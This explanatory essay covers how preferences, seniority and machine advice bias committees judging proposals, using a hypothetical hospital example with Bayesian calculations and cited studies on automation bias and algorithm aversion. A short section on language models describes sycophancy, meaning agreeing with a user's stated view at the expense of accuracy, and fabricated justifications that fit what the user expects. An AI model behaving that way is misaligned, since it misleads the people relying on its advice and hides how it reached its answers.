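# How preferences, seniority and machine advice shape the assessment of proposed solutions

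## What a human-machine decision system is, and where bias can enter

In a human-machine decision system, software supplies a score, a recommendation or an analysis, and people make or approve the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a small one, in which a hiring manager sees a suitability score for each job applicant, decides whom to interview and may ignore the score. The manager answers to a group leader, and a human resources group defines the hiring process. The group leader and the hiring process are also part of the system, and both can affect who gets an interview.

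Organisations use the same arrangement to judge proposed solutions, such as projects to fund or reforms to try. A proposer puts a solution forward, an assessor judges it, and a decider has the authority to choose. One person may hold several of these roles.

Assessors made predictable errors long before they used software. They favour the option they already prefer, defer to senior colleagues, and define the problem to fit a favoured solution. With software, they can also rely too much on the machine, and the older errors sometimes get worse and sometimes improve. Research on people deciding with machines is large and scattered. The systematic review *In the Shadow of Judgment* covers 1,493 articles published between 2016 and 2024.

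Much of that research depends on the difference between trust and reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting its advice. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) add authority, the decision rights that an organisation attaches to a machine's output. An employee may distrust a program and follow it anyway because the rules require it.

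### A hospital with two proposals

In a hypothetical hospital, emergency patients wait too long, and a committee is considering two proposals. A senior emergency consultant wants a fast-track lane, a separate stream for patients with minor complaints. A junior bed manager wants a discharge team, which would help patients who are well enough to go home leave sooner, so that newly admitted patients get a bed faster. The director chairs the committee, has the final say and already favours the fast-track lane. A program scores both proposals out of 100.

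Real hospitals face this choice. *Interventions to reduce emergency department overcrowding and their effects on patient outcomes* lists fast-track systems among the common remedies. *Reducing Emergency Department (ED) Boarding Time Through Lean Redesign* describes the bed manager's concern that admitted patients stay in the emergency department until a ward can take them, using up its capacity to treat others. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the professional body of Britain's emergency doctors, regards this as the root cause of long waits in England. Its *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance ‘no cause for celebration’* (2026) reports that patients medically fit to leave occupied an average of 13,554 beds a day.

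Bottlenecks differ between hospitals. At one of the two Swedish hospitals in *Length of stay in the emergency department*, full wards lengthened a patient's stay in the emergency department by less than four minutes, so extra beds might have cost a lot and achieved very little. The director may therefore well be right about the fast-track lane. The problem is that the committee could choose the lane without ever having tested the idea.

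### Seven stages of the decision

The committee begins by stating the problem, and the wording can favour a particular solution. "Patients with minor complaints wait too long to be seen" favours the fast-track lane, while "admitted patients wait too long for a bed" favours the discharge team. Bias can enter here through solution-first framing, which means choosing the problem statement, the criteria or the data to suit a solution already favoured. Morley, Unwin and colleagues (2018), in *Emergency department crowding*, reviewed 102 studies and found that most of the causes researchers had identified concerned who arrives and how promptly patients leave, whereas the reported solutions concentrated on the flow of patients inside the department. Solution-first framing would produce this kind of mismatch, though there could be other explanations.

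Bias can enter next through the choice of criteria. An obvious criterion for an English hospital is the share of patients who leave the emergency department within four hours, because in March 2026 hospital trusts could earn part of an £80 million fund by doing well on four-hour and twelve-hour waits. Such a target can introduce organisational bias, which is a systematic error that an organisation's ranks, rules, incentives or habits produce and that can persist when the individuals change. HSJ (2026), a British health-service journal, reported that NHS England, which oversees the country's public hospitals, was looking for improvement among children, patients who did not need admission and "near miss" breaches of the four-hour limit. RCEM's president objected that the patients at greatest risk were the sickest ones, who were waiting for beds. A committee that adopts the four-hour share as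 its main criterion favours the fast-track lane from the start, even if no member intends to.

When the committee collects options, deference to seniority can determine which ones it considers seriously. Such deference means giving a judgement or proposal more weight because of its author's rank than that rank justifies as evidence of quality. For example, the committee might put the consultant's plan on the agenda and the bed manager's in an appendix. Researchers can look for this with a label-swap test, in which they show assessors the same proposal under different labels, such as a senior or a junior author, and compare the ratings.

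Automation bias can enter next, when the committee consults the program. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. An example of the second form is when the program leaves out the cost of night staff and nobody on the committee raises it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is relying on the output less than its accuracy warrants.

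Confirmation bias can enter during the discussion, when people seek, read or weigh evidence so that it favours what they already believe or prefer. A director who prefers the fast-track lane might ask six hard questions about the evidence for the discharge team and none about the evidence for the lane.

Selective adherence can enter at the moment of decision, when people follow machine advice that matches their prior view and discount advice that does not. For example, a hospital director who already favors a fast-track lane may cite the program's score when it ranks that option first, but object that no program can capture how this hospital works when it ranks the discharge team first. Either response could be fair in a single case, so the bias shows only over many decisions or in an experiment that varies the advice. A decision that departs from the machine's recommendation is called an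 override, and it can be the better choice. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), call workers saw risk scores, some of which were miscalculated. They still screened in about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores, apparently because they had other information.

Confirmation bias can enter again when the committee reviews the result some months later, because someone has to choose which months to examine. An analysis by RCEM (2025) of an earlier incentive scheme shows how much that choice can matter. One trust improved its four-hour performance by more than 20 percentage points between February and March 2025, and March was the month that counted towards the incentive payment. A committee that reviewed only March would have declared a success, even though trusts with such spikes were the most likely to decline steeply afterwards.

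### What the machine may be

The program in the example could be one of several kinds. One is a fixed scoring model, which applies a formula that people wrote. The hospital might award up to 50 points for minutes saved, 30 for low cost and 20 for ease of introduction, and the program would add them up.

Developers build a trained predictor by fitting a formula to past cases, perhaps ten years of admissions. The predictor then estimates how much each proposal would shorten the wait. Gaps in the records weaken its estimates. If the hospital has opened several fast-track lanes but never set up a discharge team, the predictor has very little evidence for estimating a discharge team's effect. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a paper on military decision support, that modern AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from those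 they were trained in.

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, answers questions in prose. The director can ask it to compare the proposals, draft the criteria or argue the other side.

Of these programs, only the language model receives its user's opinion in words. If a director types "I am inclined towards the fast-track lane, please assess both", the model may favour that option in its answer. This tendency to agree with the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. The director's preference can still affect a fixed scoring model through the points, and a trained predictor through the choice of records, but somebody then has to change a number or a file. Colleagues can inspect that change, whereas they may have nothing to inspect after a private conversation with a chatbot.

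Language models also give reasons for their recommendations. Probasco and colleagues note that these models can fabricate justifications, which tend to fit what the user expects and may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation. These differences limit how far older experiments apply to language models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the studies of reliance on AI that multiplied around 2020 typically used models that predict a discrete label. Participants could accept or reject the label, but they had no conversation with the model that could reveal what they hoped to hear.

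### An error without a biased person

An individual's bias lies in how one person handles the evidence, so replacing a biased director with one who has no favourite solution removes it. An organisational bias would remain after the replacement, and approval rules are the clearest example.

Suppose the hospital adopts a proposal only if three assessors all approve it. Each judges independently and fairly well, approving 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, rates that Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use as an illustration. None of the three has a favourite or defers to anyone. The chance that all of them approve a good proposal is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the hospital turns away nearly half of the good ideas it receives. Other rules give the same three people very different results:

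| Approvals needed | Good proposals adopted | Bad proposals adopted |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 2% |
| Any two | 90% | 16% |
| Any one | 99% | 58% |

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out this trade-off in the 1980s, as recounted in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital may sensibly require unanimity, and lose some good reforms, if a bad one could endanger patients. But when proposals are easy to try and reverse, the same rule produces a steady error in favour of leaving things as they are, however carefully each assessor reasons.

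Adding a program can make this worse even if the program is as accurate as the people. If its approval becomes a fourth requirement, with the same 80% rate and independent errors, the share of good proposals that survive drops from 51% to 41%. In practice, assessors often make mistakes on the same cases. Unanimity then rejects fewer good proposals and lets through more bad ones than it would if their errors were independent. Li and Hai collected votes from 28 language models on four checking tasks and found substantial overlap in their errors, even between models from different families, so a panel of several models provides less independent checking than its size suggests.

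Rules about overrides also affect how much influence a machine has. Yasseri and colleagues imagine a program that recommends how to allocate work. In one office, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the recommendations are defaults, and anyone who departs from one must justify it. The same program has far more influence in the second office. An employee there may go along with a doubtful recommendation because they are busy and every override requires a form, rather than because they trust machines too much.

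### Weight on advice

To say how far advice moved somebody, a researcher has to know what that person thought beforehand. The standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, therefore has three steps, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) sets out: a first judgement, then the advice, then a final judgement. Where the judgements are numbers, the most common measure is the weight on advice (the literature mostly writes "weight of advice"):

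weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a committee member first expects the fast-track lane to cut the average wait by 20 minutes. The program's estimate is 40 minutes, and the member settles on 25. The weight is (25 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 5 / 20 = 0.25, so the member moved a quarter of the way towards the program's estimate. A weight of 0 means the member ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the member adopted it in full. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality.

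The average weight a person places on advice can mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) explains that a mean of 0.3 may come from someone who moves three tenths of the way toward the advice every time, or from someone who ignores it in 70% of trials and adopts it fully in the rest. The method of averaging also matters. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.38 for advice from a company's AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. A second calculation, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first estimate, reverses the order, with 0.65 for the AI and 0.55 for the expert. The confidence intervals for the second pair overlap widely, so neither ranking is firm.

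The formula also needs numbers, but the committee ends by choosing between two proposals. For choices, researchers often use the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the machine's. Neither measure works when the first judgement and the advice already agree, because the formula divides by zero and there is no different answer to switch to. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore treats reliance as impossible to infer in such cases. The hospital has this problem when a director's favourite gets the higher score, though the score may still affect the director. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, advice close to people's own estimates raised their confidence even when they gave it no weight. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its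 reasoning.

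## When relying on a preference, a senior person or a machine is an error

A weight on advice of 0.25 means that a committee member moved a quarter of the way from their own estimate to the program's. It doesn't show whether they should have moved further or not at all, which depends on how accurate the program is and how much of its evidence they already had. Automation bias, algorithm aversion and deference to seniority can be called errors only if there is a right amount of reliance, and probability theory offers a way to work it out.

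### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the belief before seeing the evidence. If half of all proposals turn out well, the prior odds that a new one is good are 1:1. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the proposal is good, divided by its probability if the proposal is bad. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way and should not change the belief. The posterior odds express the belief after seeing the evidence. Odds of 3:1 correspond to a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

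Suppose the hospital director approves 60% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, a ratio of 2, and the program approves 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that among good proposals, and among bad ones, knowing the director's verdict doesn't help predict the program's. The committee can then multiply the ratios. If the odds that a proposal is good start at 1:1, two approvals raise them to 6:1, a probability of about 86%.

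A rejection by the program also changes the odds that a proposal is good. The program rejects 25% of good proposals and 75% of bad ones, a ratio of 1/3, so a proposal that the director approves and the program rejects has odds of 2:3 of being good, or 40%. The odds also depend on how common good proposals are. If only one in five is good, the prior odds are 1:4, and two independent approvals raise them to 6:4, or 60%.

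The formula has no term for what the director would like to be true. If the director wants the fast-track lane just as much whether or not it would work, the wish has a likelihood ratio of 1. But years of watching such lanes succeed would be evidence, which should be counted only once, in the prior odds.

The decision depends on harm as well as probability. If adopting a bad proposal does three times as much damage as rejecting a good one, the committee should adopt a proposal only when the odds that it is good exceed 3:1. Even at odds of 6:1, one in seven proposals is bad, so a single failure does not show that anyone relied too much on the director or the program.

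Real committees seldom know these rates. A hospital sees how the proposals it adopted turned out but rarely learns how the rejected ones would have done. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding faults in the committee's reasoning than for producing exact probabilities.

### Counting one piece of evidence twice

Suppose the program's 75% and 25% come from tests in which it couldn't see the director's opinion. In use, it only repeats that opinion, as a language model may do when the director has typed it in. It approves whatever the director approves, good or bad, so its approval has a ratio of 1. The odds are 1 × 2 × 1 = 2:1, or 67%. A committee that still multiplies by 3 gets 6:1, or 86%, because it counts the director's opinion twice. If the committee requires odds above 3:1, this mistake leads it to accept a proposal it would otherwise reject.

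*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) shows that the value of a second opinion depends on how much more likely the second person is to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's blind followers always agree, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. A colleague who backs the director 80% of the time, whether or not the director is right, also adds nothing.

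Many second opinions fall between copying and independence. Suppose that among the proposals the director has approved, the program approves 80% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Its approval then has a ratio of 80/60, or 1.33, which raises the odds that a proposal is good to 2.67:1, a probability of 73%. A second opinion can add evidence even if it draws on the first. Goldman allows that a person may start from someone else's reasons, look for objections the other never considered, and agree only after answering them. A bed manager adds evidence by reading the consultant's plan this way, but not by signing because the consultant has signed.

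Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, and it does seem to need a qualification. Goldman's calculation assumes we know how reliable the person being followed is. When we don't, someone's choice to follow that person may be evidence of their reliability. If the bed manager supports this consultant after watching several consultants' plans succeed and fail, that support is some evidence of the consultant's reliability, even though the bed manager has not examined the present plan.

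Adding assessors does little to make up for overlap between them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. For k equally accurate estimates whose errors have a correlation of r between each pair, that number is k/(1 + (k − 1)r). With a correlation of 0.5, ten assessors are as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring that number above two.

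People miss this repetition even when they have all the information to spot it. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate an unknown number from clues. In one round, four computers produced the clues 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. One group saw those four numbers. Another group saw the 12 and three messages, each of which averaged the 12 with one of the other clues: 10.5, 11 and 6. This second group knew how the messages were calculated, so they could have worked out the original clues. Anyone who just averaged the four numbers they saw got 9.9, because the 12 was part of all of them.

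Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 for overlapping messages and 0.05 for separate clues, on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the simple average. With higher pay, the median for overlapping messages was still 0.65. But it fell to 0.00 in a simpler version with only two messages, and most people also answered correctly when they worked with both kinds of message and so had reason to notice the difference. People mainly struggled to notice the overlap, which suggests that a committee could avoid much of the error by asking where each opinion came from.

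A preference may make people less likely to ask whether pieces of evidence share a source. Bolte and Fan (2022) gave participants signals about their own performance on an IQ test, some of which could have come from the same source. Participants underestimated how likely identical signals were to share a source, and did so more when the signals were flattering. The difference disappeared when the signals had no bearing on their self-image. A director with two favourable reports on the fast-track lane may be slow to discover that both used the same data.

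### Relying too little and double counting at once

Someone can give a machine's advice too little weight and still count its evidence twice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Their judgements improved when its predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain.

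To find out why, the researchers compared each radiologist's answers with what Bayes' rule would give. They expressed the weight on each source as an exponent on its odds or likelihood ratio, where 1 means full weight and 0 means none. A person shows automation bias if the exponent is larger for the AI than for their own judgement, and automation neglect, a form of algorithm aversion, if it is smaller. The best-fitting exponents were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists also appeared to treat the two as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray.

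If the hospital director used the same exponents, the odds after two approvals would be 3^0.26 × 2^0.88, or about 2.4:1, which is 71%. That is 15 percentage points too low if the program's evidence is independent of the director's, and 4 points too high if the program has only repeated the director's view. Giving the program little weight therefore causes a large error when it has new evidence, but limits the error when it does not.

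Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out the correct exponents under simplified assumptions about the evidence. If two sources are equally informative, each one's ratio should be raised to the power 1/(1 + overlap), where overlap is the share of evidence they have in common. Two approvals with a ratio of 3 each would give 9:1 with no overlap, about 4.3:1 with half the evidence in common (an exponent of 2/3 each), and 3:1 with complete overlap.

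Their model also shows that a better machine can make a person less accurate. This can happen when the person gives the machine full weight, ignores the overlap in their evidence, and already has more than half of the machine's evidence, because a more capable machine then supplies more evidence to double-count. Some distrust is useful in such a case, but in others it only reduces accuracy. Among 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two older language models, participants gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The authors estimate that correcting this would have added 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with the stronger model and almost nothing with the weaker one. The overlap in those data was too small for them to measure well how far people noticed it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to numerical estimates,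 where ignoring overlap likewise does no harm if there is none.

A committee may be unable to tell how much two sources overlap. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) proves that in that situation, when there are two possible truths and two actions to choose from, using the single best source and ignoring the rest gives the best guaranteed result. In the hospital example, with equal prior odds and equally harmful mistakes, the program is right 75% of the time and the director 65%, so the committee would follow the program alone. This rule is for the worst case, and a committee that can trace where the program got its data should be able to do better.

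### Whether rank is evidence

There is a reasonable argument for deferring to senior people:

1. Senior people are, on average, better judges than junior people.
2. Rank therefore carries information about the quality of a judgement or proposal.
3. So an assessor should give rank some weight.

If 60% of senior colleagues' proposals work and 50% of junior colleagues' do, a committee that knows nothing else should start with odds of 3:2 that a senior colleague's proposal will work and 1:1 that a junior colleague's will. Ignoring rank would waste information. In an emergency, with no time to examine the reasons for a proposal, rank may be the best information available.

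The first premise may be false in a given organisation, because people also rise through long service or by agreeing with their superiors. Mizrahi similarly argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements cannot be trustworthy evidence if they are unreliable. Goldman lists credentials as only one of several things an outsider can check, along with the experts' arguments, whether further experts agree, the experts' interests and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide. Interests can also matter a great deal. In a comparison Goldman cites, 38% of cancer-drug studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A senior consultant who would gain staff from a fast-track lane also has an interest.

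Even if the premises are true, it follows only that rank should get some weight. In the example, rank raises the probability from 50% to 60%, and it should have a smaller effect in at least three situations.

Relying on a senior person is an error when the assessors can judge the content directly. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, argues that an expert's belief is a sign that good arguments exist, so a person who knows the arguments fully has very little left to learn from the expert's standing. He compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Knowing that it is night gives someone more reason to expect a slippery pavement, but if they already know the sprinkler is on, the hour tells them nothing more about the pavement.

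Yudkowsky concedes that authority never loses all its value. Experts are more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take decades of experience. A commenter on the essay adds that the arguments people state are often a small part of what convinced them. Another points out that audiences overestimate their ability to follow technical arguments. These are good objections, and they suggest applying the principle claim by claim. The hospital committee can count the beds holding patients who are fit to leave, so the consultant's rank should add almost nothing on that point. The consultant's experience deserves more weight on how nurses and patients will behave once a fast-track lane opens, because that is harder to judge from a document.

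Rank also loses much of its value when the person earned it in another field. The consultant became senior by treating emergency patients, but the discharge team depends on ward routines, transport and home care, which the junior bed manager deals with every day. The committee could apply the 60% success rate here only if it came from proposals about discharge, which the bed manager may be better at judging.

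Finally, the evidence may already include the senior person's view. If the consultant helped choose the criteria, supplied the estimate of minutes saved or wrote the case for the lane, the committee has already taken the consultant's judgement into account, and giving extra weight to rank would count it twice. The way proposals are selected can even make seniority a sign of a weaker proposal. If junior staff have to get past two sceptical managers to reach the committee, while senior staff can add an item to the agenda themselves, the junior proposals that arrive may be better.

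### When a friendly source is the right one to consult

Seeking evidence that favours one's own view can be defended in a similar way. A person with time for only one source may learn more from one that leans toward their view. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, worked out when this is true.

Applied to the hospital, their model has a director who believes with probability p that the fast-track lane is better than the discharge team, and who can ask one of two advisers. The friendly adviser always recommends the lane when it is better, and recommends it with probability f even when the discharge team is better. The opposed adviser always recommends the discharge team when it is better, and recommends it with probability g even when the lane is better.

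A director who follows the friendly adviser goes wrong only when the discharge team is better but the adviser recommends the lane, which has a probability of (1 − p) × f. The probability of going wrong by following the opposed adviser is p × g, so the opposed adviser is the better choice only if p × g is smaller than (1 − p) × f.

Suppose p is 80% and f and g are both 0.5. Following the friendly adviser leaves a 10% chance of a mistake. Following the opposed adviser leaves a 40% chance, so the director would do better to ignore that advice and choose the lane, with a 20% chance of a mistake. The friendly adviser is useful because the answer may be unwelcome. If this adviser recommends the discharge team, the director can be sure the team is the better choice, because the adviser never recommends it when the lane is better.

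Montanari and Nunnari tested the model on 201 people in the United States, who guessed whether a ball drawn from an urn was blue or red, with blue always more likely. Before each guess, participants chose to consult either a blue-leaning or a red-leaning expert. When the ball was not the colour an expert leaned towards, the chance that the expert would mislead was either 0.5 for both experts, or 0.7 for the blue-leaning expert and 0.3 for the red-leaning one. The mistake rates below are for a person who makes the best use of the expert's answer.

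| Chance of blue | Experts | Mistakes with blue-leaning expert | Mistakes with red-leaning expert | How often participants chose the blue-leaning expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Equally reliable | 20% | 30% | 66% |
| 80% | Equally reliable | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 60% | Red-leaning more reliable | 28% | 18% | 24% |
| 80% | Red-leaning more reliable | 14% | 20% | 24% |

In the last row, the friendly expert was the better choice, but participants avoided it about three times out of four. They seem to have picked the more reliable expert without considering how likely blue was to begin with. Participants sought opposing evidence too often here, so a record of someone consulting friendly sources does not by itself establish confirmation bias.

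However, the defence assumes that the director can consult only one adviser, whereas a hospital committee can usually hear both. The friendly adviser must also be willing to disagree. If f is 1, the recommendation is always the same and carries no information, and even if f is 0.5, a favourable answer has a ratio of only 2. The director must then act on an unwelcome answer, which participants often failed to do. Finally, the experimenters told participants how likely blue was, whereas a director who starts at 80% because the lane was their own idea is using a preference in place of evidence, which the model does not support.

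### What a label-swap test can prove

Senior staff may write better proposals, so higher ratings for their proposals do not show that assessors defer to seniority. A label-swap test avoids this problem if it gives all assessors the same text and randomly assigns each one to see a senior or junior label. The two groups are then alike on average, so a difference in ratings too large to be due to chance must come from the label.

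The difference does not prove that assessors were wrong to use the label. If they put the chance of success at 60% with the senior name and 50% with the junior one, they have treated seniority as multiplying the odds of success by 1.5. That could be right if the odds are that much higher for comparable senior proposals and the text leaves the proposal's quality uncertain. It is too much if the hospital's records show no such gap. Researchers can make the test more decisive by planting an error that every assessor can check, such as a cost total that does not add up. Rank is not evidence about whether the sum is correct, so the error should lower both ratings equally.

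The labels also have to differ only in rank. "Senior consultant" and "junior bed manager" differ in profession too, so a senior and a junior bed manager would be a cleaner comparison. Finding no difference is weak evidence of fairness, because assessors may guess the purpose of the test, and a stranger named on a form cannot affect their careers as a real superior can. Deference may also have influenced the earlier decision about which proposals reached the assessors.

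Small effects require many ratings. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each assessor gives one rating, the number needed under each label is about 16 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. Suppose ratings out of 100 have a standard deviation of 15 points. A gap of 3 points, enough to decide a close contest, is an effect of 0.2 and needs about 390 ratings per label to detect, or nearly 800 in all. A gap of 7.5 points needs about 63 per label. A hospital with eight assessors per label could reliably detect only a gap of more than 20 points, so its own trial is unlikely to settle the question.

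Fewer assessors are needed if each one rates under both labels, because this removes the difference between strict and generous people. Agarwal and colleagues used this approach because radiologists were expensive to recruit, and they left at least two weeks before the same person read a case again. In a label-swap test, an assessor might still recognise a proposal under another name. Researchers can instead give each person two different proposals, one with a senior label and one with a junior label, and swap the labels for the next person. If the two ratings from one person have a correlation of 0.5, about 200 assessors are enough to detect the 3-point gap.

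## Following the machine too much or too little

Researchers can also use a label-swap test to compare a person with a machine, by telling some assessors that a piece of wrong advice came from a colleague and others that it came from a program. Few studies of automation bias do this, and their headline figures range from 4% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how easily people could check the advice.

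### Errors of commission and omission

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias, which grew out of aviation research. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a phrase from this tradition that describes automation as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". This means that people use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of carefully gathering and weighing information themselves.

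The two forms of automation bias are errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice from the machine, and errors of omission, in which they miss something it did not flag, such as the cost of night staff.

Most experiments measure only errors of commission, because wrong advice is easy to plant. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. To measure errors of omission, researchers must include something the machine has missed and give people a chance to report it.

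The few results on omission are worrying. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. In one, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists made more errors of commission than experienced ones, but errors of omission were similar in all groups. Another team found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than a false alarm. People can check a false alarm by looking where the AI pointed, but to catch a miss they have to do the full search the AI was meant to spare them.

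### Justified trust

Following a machine that turns out to be wrong is not always a bias, because checking its advice takes time and is worth doing only if it prevents enough harm.

Suppose the program omits a serious cost from one proposal in 20, each omission costs the hospital £20,000, and a £200 check finds 80% of them. The check saves £800 per proposal on average (1/20 × 0.8 × £20,000), so a committee that skips it relies on the program too much. If the program omits a cost from only one proposal in 200, the check saves only £80 on average, and skipping it is sensible even though an error will occasionally get through.

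It is hard to judge whether people rely too much on very accurate machines, because checking an accurate aid less is reasonable, up to a point. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. To establish a bias, a study has to show that people skipped checks that were worth the effort, or followed advice they had good reason to reject.

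### Anchoring, and a test with teachers

People also give too much weight to whatever number they see first, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring, and a colleague's estimate can cause it as easily as a program's. So a committee that stays too close to the program's figure may not trust machines any more than it trusts people.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two with a label-swap test on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grader. A list beside it marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while others saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too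 lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance from the fair grade under the colleague label. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

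The suggested grade of 5 was 3 points too harsh. Teachers corrected about half of that error, whether they thought a colleague or the machine had made it. Most of the uncorrected error was present even when they thought it was a colleague's, so anchoring or reluctance to contradict anyone could explain that part. Automation bias explains at most the additional 0.2 to 0.3 points under the machine label, and only for harsh grades.

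It is unclear why harsh grades should matter. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a strict AI as a competent one, and their analysis attributes more than half of the effect to perceived ability. But the teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying that choice. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, even when it was harsh.

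### Algorithm aversion

People can also rely on a machine too little. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans overall. Seeing a program make a mistake is a good reason to trust it less than before, but not to prefer a person who makes more mistakes.

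Rejecting correct machine advice can have consequences as serious as those of automation bias. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They may have done so because they expected an attack rather than because they distrusted machines. The same uncertainty about the reason arises whenever someone ignores good advice.

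People may also ignore advice because they are confident in their own judgement. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they overestimated their own accuracy. Yet they also put in less effort when the AI was confident, leaving some of their work to it.

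People's opinions of a machine are a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice as worse when it carried an AI label, but still relied on it.

It may seem that someone with little automation bias must have a lot of algorithm aversion, but the two concern different cases. Automation bias shows when the machine is wrong, and aversion shows when it is right. Suppose a program gives 100 pieces of wrong advice and 100 pieces of right advice:

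| Person | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100 | 0 |
| Ignores everything | 0 | 100 |
| Checks well | 5 | 5 |
| Follows only welcome advice | 50 | 50 |

A person who checks advice well makes few errors of either kind. Kahn and colleagues make this point, but they also hold that high automation bias necessarily means low aversion. The last row is a counterexample, at least if half of each kind of advice is welcome. Selective adherence, which means following advice only when it suits one's prior view, can lead the same person to make many errors of both kinds.

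### What the West Point percentages count

Kahn and colleagues tested both errors on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public who were also aged about 22 and had attended university. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which all the identifying features were at least partly visible.

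Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and rejected right advice in 44.4%. For the public, the figures were 9.0% and 45.1%. The large gap between the two kinds of error does not show that either group was far more averse to the AI than biased towards it.

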